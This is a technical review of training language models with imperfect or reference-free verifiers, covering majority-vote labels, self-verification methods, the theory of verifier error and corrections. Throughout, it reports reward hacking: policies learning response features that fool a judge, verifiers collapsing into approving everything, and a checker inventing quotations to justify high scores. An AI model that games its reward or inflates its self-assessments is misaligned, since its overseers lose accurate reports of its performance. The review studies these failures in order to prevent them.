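Majority labels are often wrong, yet training on them works, at least briefly. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is because each update adds up the gradients, or proposed parameter changes, from many queries. A query's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that query, so a wrong label hardly affects its own problem. Wrong labels do harm mainly when many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

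They compared the update from majority labels, G_mv, with the update from reference answers on the same responses, G_gold:

G_mv = (1 − β) · G_gold + E

Here β is the part of the correct update that is lost, which mostly just slows training, and E is the part that points in other directions. If the errors are unrelated, their sum grows with the square root of the batch size, while the correct signal grows in proportion to the batch size. A batch four times as large then has four times the signal and only twice the error. But if the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't reduce them relative to it.

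On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two updates pointed in the same direction once the researchers corrected for sampling noise, with a cosine within error of 1. In one batch, 76 queries had a wrong majority answer, and the researchers estimated that the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted reference-based rewards. Flipping 20% at random left the cosine at about 1, but flipping 20% by a rule that rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones cut it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed away from the correct direction. This suggests that a model can still learn from its majority answers if it forgets a leak in one problem and misreads a date in another, but probably not if it ignores the outflow in every tank problem, at least if it practises on many of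 them.

Even unrelated errors did some harm over a whole run. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base, majority labels had raised the accuracy of single answers on 500 mathematics problems by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from reference answers. But the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points from reference answers, so the model mostly learned to give its usual answer more reliably. The errors also accumulated across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. These runs were much too short to show the collapses that appear after hundreds of steps, so the batch argument explains the early success but is not evidence that it will last.

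### CoVerRL: checking the majority answer

To catch errors that most of the responses share, Pan and colleagues have the same model check the majority answer before training on it. Each round of CoVerRL has five steps:

1. The model writes 32 responses to a query, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. Acting as the verifier, it judges up to eight of the responses that gave this answer. The query stays in the round only if more than half of the judgements are "correct".
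3. The model writes an equal number of judgements on a response with the least common answer. It earns reward for calling the majority answer correct and the rare answer incorrect.
4. Wherever it judged a response wrong, it writes six revisions, which earn reward if they match the majority answer.
5. GRPO updates the model on the solving, checking and revising together.

The third step can help if most majority answers are right, even though it looks circular to train the verifier on the labels it is supposed to filter. The verifier then sees many more true contrasts than false ones and has to learn reasons that apply across problems. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong answers it filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed at about 5%. Label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. A filter with those final rates would raise the accuracy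 of labels that are 70% correct to about 82%, so the rest of the rise probably came from the model getting better at solving the problems.

The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests and one science test, after the model had a chance to revise its answer.

| Model | Before training | Majority labels alone | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.1% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.0% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
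| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 41.1% | 45.8% |

The models also became better at judging their own answers. On the standard 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's judgements rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, but Llama's accuracy on the science test fell slightly, from 56.9% to 55.2%.

Training the model to verify mattered more than filtering. Without the filter, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 70.3% on the 500 problems after revision, compared with 71.9% for the full method. With the filter but without training to verify, it scored 64.6%, no better than with majority labels alone. A simpler filter that dropped queries where the model's answers showed little agreement helped at first, but stopped helping as the answers came to agree on nearly every query.

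The verifier can also become too strict. When Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with an existing method for training a model to verify and revise, the verifier came to reject every solution, and accuracy fell almost to zero. They attribute this to an imbalance between positive and negative examples, though that version also used PPO instead of GRPO. When the verifier was allowed to skip its reasoning, its critiques shrank from over 500 tokens to "The answer is correct" within 100 steps, and its judgements were less accurate.

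CoVerRL needs no reference answers in training, but a program must be able to count which answer the model gives most often. The method therefore doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as writing a travel post about Hawaii, because 32 different posts have no majority answer.

### Does learning to check help with solving?

CoVerRL trains solving and judging at once, so it can't show how much each skill contributes to the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* separates them by training one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. The labels for judging came from reference answers. Each judging batch contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, and the researchers left out problems that the model had failed every time.

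The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, followed by accuracy in judging another model's solutions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, untrained | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

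Training the model to check answers, with no reward for its own solutions, improved its problem solving about as much as training it to solve problems. Its solutions were also shorter, averaging 1,152 tokens for the 7B model after it learned to check, compared with 4,458 after it learned to solve.

The researchers conclude that the benefit goes only one way, because learning to solve didn't make the models better at checking. The results for the two smaller models support this, but learning to solve raised the 7B model's checking score by 4.3 points, nearly as much as learning to check did. The one-way pattern may weaken as models get larger, but results from three small models from 2024 aren't enough to tell.

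The result is a reason to train one model both to solve problems and to check solutions, and the paper reports further gains when the model learns to check first or alternates between the two. But a model that supplies its own labels can gain reward by being lenient, whereas a verifier trained with reference labels loses reward whenever it approves a wrong solution.

### Soft-SVeRL: a penalty for saying yes too often

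In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit and a list of forbidden words. The model judged its own responses and earned reward when it approved them. Within 400 steps, its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse" because the model, acting as verifier, drifts towards approving everything.

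Freezing the verifier prevents that drift but may barely improve the policy. When the untrained model served as a fixed verifier, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost the same as its starting score. Dash and colleagues therefore keep training the verifier and add several safeguards.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, first turns each instruction into a checklist. The policy writes responses, and the same model votes J times on whether each response meets each criterion. A criterion passes if at least 75% of the votes are "Yes". If s is the share of criteria that pass, the response earns

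R = 1 if s = 1, and β · s otherwise

where β sets the value of partial success.

The votes also supply new training labels for the verifier. A criterion becomes a positive example if at least 75% of its votes are "Yes" (six of eight) and a negative example if at most 37.5% are (three of eight). The method discards the cases in between. The verifier trains on these labels together with a fixed set of gold labels, which are known to be correct. The method therefore uses outside answers, though not for the responses it is currently rewarding.

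The last safeguard is a penalty on "Yes" votes for responses that failed at least one criterion. The full objective is

J = J_gen + λ_v · J_ver − λ_p · J_part

where J_gen rewards the responses, J_ver rewards correct verdicts on the labelled examples, J_part measures the "Yes" votes on failed responses, and the two λs set the weights.

Suppose the checklist for the tank problem has three criteria: the response accounts for the leak, shows its calculation and answers in minutes. Response B gets two "Yes" votes out of eight on the leak and eight out of eight on each of the others. It earns β · 2/3, and the leak criterion becomes a negative example. The penalty discourages the two mistaken votes on the leak, but also the 16 correct votes on the other criteria, which may be why a large penalty did harm. If seven of the eight votes had wrongly approved B on the leak, B would have passed every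 criterion, avoided the penalty and entered the training data as a positive example. The penalty reduces the reward for leniency, but it can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes with confidence.

The researchers added the safeguards in stages, training each version for 100 steps.

| Version | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Gold labels, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
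| Gold labels, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6% |
| The model's own labels added | 76.3% |
| The same with 8 votes | 77.0% |

Preventing the collapse is useful, but a gain of 3.1 points is modest. Training with a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier and the same checklists raised the score to 82.4% in 200 steps. The stabilised runs were much shorter than the 400-step run that collapsed, so it isn't clear that the safeguards would prevent collapse over 400 steps.

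### RecurSE: a judge that grades its own critiques

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to the verifier alone. The model reads a response and a checklist, writes a critique, and answers "YES" or "NO" for each criterion. A copy of the same model then writes a meta-critique and scores the first critique from 0 to 4. That score is the only reward. The copy receives the updated parameters after every step, so it changes along with the verifier.

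In an early design, the checker also answered "YES" or "NO". Training that made the verifier answer "YES" more often had the same effect on the checker, so the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 73.0%. Switching the checker to a numerical score removed this effect. The reward then rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7%. The researchers also gave no reward to critiques that contained the markers for a checker's score, because a verifier could otherwise insert a score of 4 into its own critique.

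The new format reduced the leniency without removing it. Late in training, the checker gave 3s and 4s to mediocre critiques and sometimes invented quotations to justify them. Liu and colleagues therefore stop training early, using 100 prompts whose labels people had verified. These labels never enter the reward. Let A be the verifier's accuracy on these prompts, and let e be the average error in the checker's score, divided by 4 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The stopping rule looks for the peak of

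V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

The checker's error counts double because training compares the scores of two critiques, and both scores can be wrong.

For Qwen3.5-9B, V peaked at 0.74 around step 130. By step 200, the verifier's accuracy on the 100 prompts had risen further, from 73.7% to 75.9%, but the checker's average error had grown from 1.03 to 1.32 points, so V fell to about 0.70. Other tests confirmed that stopping at step 130 was right. Accuracy on medical checklists rose from 82.5% before training to 85.9% at step 130, then fell to 82.9% by step 200. Choosing the step by accuracy alone would have meant stopping at step 180, where scores fell short of the best achievable by an average of 5.4 points instead of 1.2. With Gemma-4-E4B-it, both rules picked step 160, so the evidence that the extra term helps comes mainly from one run.

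The ablations replaced the synchronised checker with other sources of training. The table gives peak results, except for imitation, which has only a final result. The last column shows the correlation with human ratings of summaries.

| Source of training | The 100 prompts | Medical | Choosing between two responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 0.422 |
| Synchronised checker | 73.7% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 0.441 |
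| Frozen checker | 62.7% | 85.0% | 76.5% | 0.442 |
| Separate 27B checker | 73.1% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 0.471 |
| Agreement among its own verdicts | 65.3% | 82.5% | 73.1% | 0.447 |
| Imitating stronger models | 70.2% | 83.5% | 77.1% | 0.394 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a checker that improves along with the verifier beats a larger fixed one. The table supports this only in part, because the 27B checker did better on two of the three tests outside the training material. There is stronger evidence on the 100 prompts that the improving checker beats the frozen one, but their scores are much closer on the medical test, and there is no such evidence on summaries. Rewarding agreement failed here too, and accuracy on the 100 prompts fell to 56.5%, below the untrained model's.

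The trained verifier also produced better preference labels for training another model. Qwen3.6-27B scored 80.9% on difficult science questions before training, 79.0% after DPO on the untrained verifier's labels, and 81.5% after DPO on the trained verifier's. Most of the 2.5-point difference between the two DPO runs arose because the untrained verifier's labels lowered the score. The trained verifier's labels raised it by only 0.6 points.

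## What wrong judgements do to the model trained on them

Whether a verifier's errors ruin the policy trained on it depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Some verifiers with very few errors ruin the policy, while some with many errors still train a good one.

Much of the evidence comes from checkers that had an answer key or unit tests, because their mistakes are easier to count. The error rates won't carry over to reference-free verifiers, but the effects on training largely should, since GRPO treats a reward the same way whatever produced it.

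### Random errors

Suppose the verifier's mistakes are random, so that the chance of one depends only on whether the response is correct. Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and r the reward the verifier gives. A correct response earns 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one earns 1 with probability a, so the expected reward is

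E[r | r*] = a + (1 − a − b) · r*

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant a. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

J = 1 − a − b

This is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index.

A verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7 has a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and J = 0.6. Suppose half of a large group of responses to the tank problem say 20 minutes and half say 15. A perfect verifier gives them advantages of +1 and −1. With this verifier, right answers get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. The overall mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the average advantages are +0.61 and −0.61. Training still favours the right answer, but about 61% as strongly as with a perfect verifier.

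When J = 0, the verifier accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, so its rewards give training no direction. A coin toss has J = 0, and so does a verifier that approves everything (a = 1, b = 0). When J is below zero, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse. A verifier that always overlooks the leak accepts the wrong answer, 15, and rejects the right one, 20, so its J on this query is −1, even if its average J over all queries is high.

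Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this argument to a whole training run. If p is the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer, their simplest version predicts

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. As long as J is positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

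They tested the prediction on Python tasks with unit tests, so their checker had a reference. They flipped its verdicts at random and trained Qwen2.5-3B for 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
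| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Accuracy falls as J falls, as predicted, but the runs were too short to show whether those with noisy judgements would eventually catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 was faster than the formula implies, since a J this close to zero should change the model slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may have written longer responses, which would have lowered J further because the software gave no reward to responses over the length limit.

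The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives here. One reason is that, by the formula, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, this gap is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When right answers are rare, the few rewards a strict verifier gives them stand out, while a lenient verifier also rewards many wrong answers, so the rewards for right ones stand out less. Once most answers are right, false negatives do more harm.

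Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles at a point that depends on J, so more training steps can't fully make up for the noise.

In their survey *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi report that policies often tolerate considerable random error. In an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues with a reference-based checker, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on 500 mathematics problems after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.4. J alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, even when the errors are random.

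### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

The derivation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to approve any wrong response. But often some feature of the response, such as its wording or layout, makes approval more likely, and a policy can learn to produce that feature.

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses to a hard query. The verifier accepts all 30 correct responses, along with two of the 70 wrong ones, which contain a feature that it always accepts. The false positive rate is 2/70, or about 3%, and J is 0.97, so by the random-error formula training should go almost perfectly. But responses with the feature always earn the reward, while those without it earn it only 30 times in 98. The policy can also add the feature easily, even if it lacks the skill to answer correctly. GRPO reinforces the feature, more responses contain it, and the false positive rate rises. If the policy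 adds the feature instead of solving the problem, the reward can approach its maximum while accuracy falls to zero.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on fairly simple tasks by building chosen errors into a checker that had a reference. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker. One exploitable error brought it down to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit an error that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how common the exploitable feature was at the start, multiplied by how much extra reward it brought. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome.

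Unaltered verifiers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into worthless responses that the judge approved. They also describe one by Agrawal, Liu and Huang in which a policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the reward. Their survey lists both experiments as reference-based, so using a reference does not guarantee safety.

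If the policy can't cause the errors, the damage is usually milder. Incomplete unit tests in one Python dataset raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2. Wrong reference answers did more harm when Zhu and Kang took them from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all were. Of these experiments, this one is probably closest to a verifier that shares the solver's misreadings.

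### A weak judge in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed the process in training that used checklists instead of reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models checked the verdicts. The panel is a better judge than either verifier, but it can still be wrong.

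Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

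These figures count only new approvals, so they don't mean that 65% of all the weak verifier's approvals were wrong. The share can also rise without the policy getting worse, because real improvements run out. But results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, suggest that the policy did get worse. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Before training, the weak verifier had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong one on 92.1%.

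Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt, sample responses o, and measure how much less likely the same policy is to write them without the checklist:

Δ = average per token of [log p(o | q) − log p(o | q, checklist)]

A Δ near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if given the checklist. Across the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising to the end and showed no sign of a problem.

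Even the strong verifier didn't ensure better answers. Judges using the checklists preferred the policy trained with that verifier, but judges without them preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The new responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar decline in medical answers to adding up points for separate criteria. In one response, the advice to call emergency services came only after 2,165 characters, and points for easier criteria could offset the delay. Keeping the same criteria but giving credit for related ones only when all of them held recovered a third of the lost quality. The tank checklist has the same weakness, since it gives Response B 2/5 for showing its calculation and stating its answer in minutes.

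### Why test accuracy predicts training value poorly

Developers usually choose a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works for judges that had the reference answer, using a different *VerifyBench* from the one by Li and colleagues. Each of four language models served as the judge in training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with the judges that had 61% and 81% accuracy made the model worse, while training with those that had 92% and 95% improved it.

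Four judges and one small policy are too few to establish a threshold between 81% and 92%. The result also conflicts with the theory of random errors. Half of the benchmark's responses were correct, so 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of about 0.62, which should only have slowed learning. The judge's errors were probably either not random or more common on the policy's responses than on the benchmark's.

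The range doesn't apply to judging without references either. The best of 12 models reached only 80.2% on the same benchmark without them, yet ScalePRM's verifier, which also used no references, improved its policy considerably.

A more accurate verifier may also improve the trained policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a reference-based verifier that was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker but improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

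Zhang, Li and colleagues used judges with checklists but no reference answers, and found that less accurate judgements sometimes trained better policies. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, scores from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but policies trained on the scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. A likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. True-or-false verdicts give the same reward to two responses that pass every criterion, while scores of 7 and 8 would separate them. Most of the gains were small, and the policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters, but the mechanism should apply to larger ones too.

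A verifier that works on one task can do harm on another. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, studied models that answer questions about images. The model being trained wrote four responses to each question, and a Gemini model scored them without the reference answer. DPO then trained the first model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, this raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and by 8.0 points on new ones.

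On MMMU, which covers many subjects, the same method raised accuracy on the training questions by an average of 3.52 points across three models and two verifiers, but lowered accuracy on unseen questions by 1.42 points. A developer who tested only on the training questions would have missed the drop.

Lin separates two possible causes by comparing the directions of three updates. The verifier's preferences produce g_V, correct preferences on the same questions produce g_P, and correct preferences on unseen questions produce g_Q. Then

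F = cos(g_V, g_P) and T = cos(g_P, g_Q)

F is low when the verifier steers training in the wrong direction, and T is low when even correct training doesn't carry over to unseen questions. If the angles corresponding to F and T add up to less than 90 degrees, a small update from the verifier's preferences must help on the unseen questions. If they add up to more, the update may help or harm.

Both problems appeared on MMMU. Training on correct preferences raised accuracy on unseen questions by only 0.80 points, so much of the apparent gain would have disappeared even with a perfect verifier. In one case where this training did carry over to unseen questions (T = 0.31), the verifier's update pointed slightly away from the direction that helped on them (cosine −0.13).

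### Correcting, weighting and retraining

If a developer knows a and b, a simple formula removes the bias from random errors:

r̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, an accepted response gets 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they should. GRPO would undo this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after this normalization. The correction also magnifies noise when J is small, because it divides by J.

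Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from applying such corrections to rule-based rewards with references, and up to 6.7 points with reward models whose error rates they had estimated from labelled examples. A related correction failed on labels copied from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody in the survey had tested these corrections against errors that the policy can exploit. The error rates also change as the policy improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found a lower true negative rate on a strong solver's answers than on a weak solver's. For a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers, that drop would cut J from 0.58 to 0.07.

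Soft weights let a verifier influence a label without deciding it. Suppose the correct answer is 20 minutes, but four responses say 15 and three say 20. The verifier accepts one of the 15s and two of the 20s. If an accepted response counts as three votes and a rejected one counts as one, 15 gets six votes and 20 gets seven, so the correct answer wins. In work by Liao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier that used tools had a precision of only 25% to 39%. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat ordinary majority labels in all 15 comparisons, but using the same verdicts to discard responses did harm.

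A stricter rule did better in Lin's comparison on MMMU. The comparison uses one model and one verifier, without reference answers, and averages the trained versions' results over three runs.

| Training data | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.4% |
| All of the verifier's preferences | 50.5% |
| All, with a loss that allows for reversed preferences | 52.0% |
| All, weighted by the verifier's confidence in the winner | 52.4% |
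| Only pairs with a confidently approved winner | 54.0% |
| The same questions with correct preferences | 54.8% |

The strict rule keeps a pair only if the winner's score is high, regardless of the difference between the two scores. This raised the share of correct winners from 41% to 64%. Selecting pairs with a large difference in scores didn't help, because a wrong answer can score much higher than a worse one. On unseen questions, training with the strict rule also beat unfiltered training in all six combinations of model and verifier. However, the test had only 200 questions, so a difference of one or two points between methods could easily be chance.

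Retraining the verifier on the policy's current outputs directly addresses the changing error rates, but there is little evidence about it. The nearest case in Gupta and Joshi's survey is again by Li, Wu and Liu, who trained their judge to reject inputs that had fooled it. False positives during policy training fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets recurred. But a new search still found weaknesses that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

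RLAC's experiments also suggest that verifiers need regular updates, since a fixed critic became worse at exposing errors as the generator adapted. RLAC used outside tests to check which criticisms were right. A verifier that retrains on its own verdicts has no such check, so its consistent mistakes will probably persist.

### Outside checks on a few samples

Training on majority answers tends to collapse in long runs. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether a few true labels can prevent this. They could get the true answer for 20% of the problems. Training still collapsed when they chose the problems at random or by the spread of the answers. Choosing the problems where the true answer would change the training update most gave the largest gain and avoided the collapse.

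They measured this change as the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages:

s = ‖A − Ã‖

A uses the true answer as the label and Ã uses the majority answer. If the majority is right, s is 0 and obtaining the true label changes nothing. In the earlier example of ten tank responses, where 15 minutes appeared twice and the correct 20 once, the majority label gave the 15s an advantage of +2 and everything else −0.5. The true label would give the 20 an advantage of +3 and everything else about −0.33, so the distance is about 4.8. If none of the responses had been correct, the true label would have given them all an advantage of 0, for a distance of about 3.2. A true label therefore makes the most difference when the majority is wrong but the right answer is somewhere in the group.

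Random selection probably fell short because many of its checks went to labels that were already right. If 40% of the majority labels are wrong, checking a random 20% of problems leaves 32% wrong, while checking the same number of wrongly labelled problems leaves 20%. In AURA, random selection did almost as well as careful selection, but AURA also used each human label to correct similar items.

Computing s requires the true label, so Wang, Lu and colleagues trained two small networks to predict s. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the policy's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and how much the answers agree. The other estimates how many of the remaining responses are correct. The method keeps the majority labels that look reliable, obtains the true labels with the highest predicted value and drops the other problems. With 20% of the true labels, it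 consistently beat majority-label training on mathematics and logic and came much closer to the results of training with every true label.

A proof checker can also supply the outside check. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Chen and colleagues that accepts a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean can verify it. One model averaged 35.4% over nine tests when trained with this method and 35.6% when trained with true answers. The method's precision was 84.5% rather than 100%, presumably in part because a model first has to translate the question and answer into formal language, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful.

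Exploitable errors need far more frequent checks. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a trusted checker on every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the ordinary checker. A developer who finds such an error should fix the ordinary checker rather than rely on occasional trusted checks to outweigh the error.

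### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results each came from a single run. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training. Little is known about how a much larger policy would behave if trained with a reference-free judge of legal advice or travel writing.

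Relying on Qwen is a particular problem because some of its gains may have little to do with the reward. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the standard 500 mathematics problems with random rewards, which have a J of 0, and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. ScalePRM gave the same Qwen model coin-toss rewards and saw no improvement on its tests, so the effect depends on the set-up.

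The model may have memorized the problems. Given the first 60% of each one, it completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about whether memorization explains the gains. Gupta and Joshi recommend that anyone testing a verifier as a reward also run a random-reward control, use a second family of models, and include test problems newer than the model. They also recommend measuring a and b on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.
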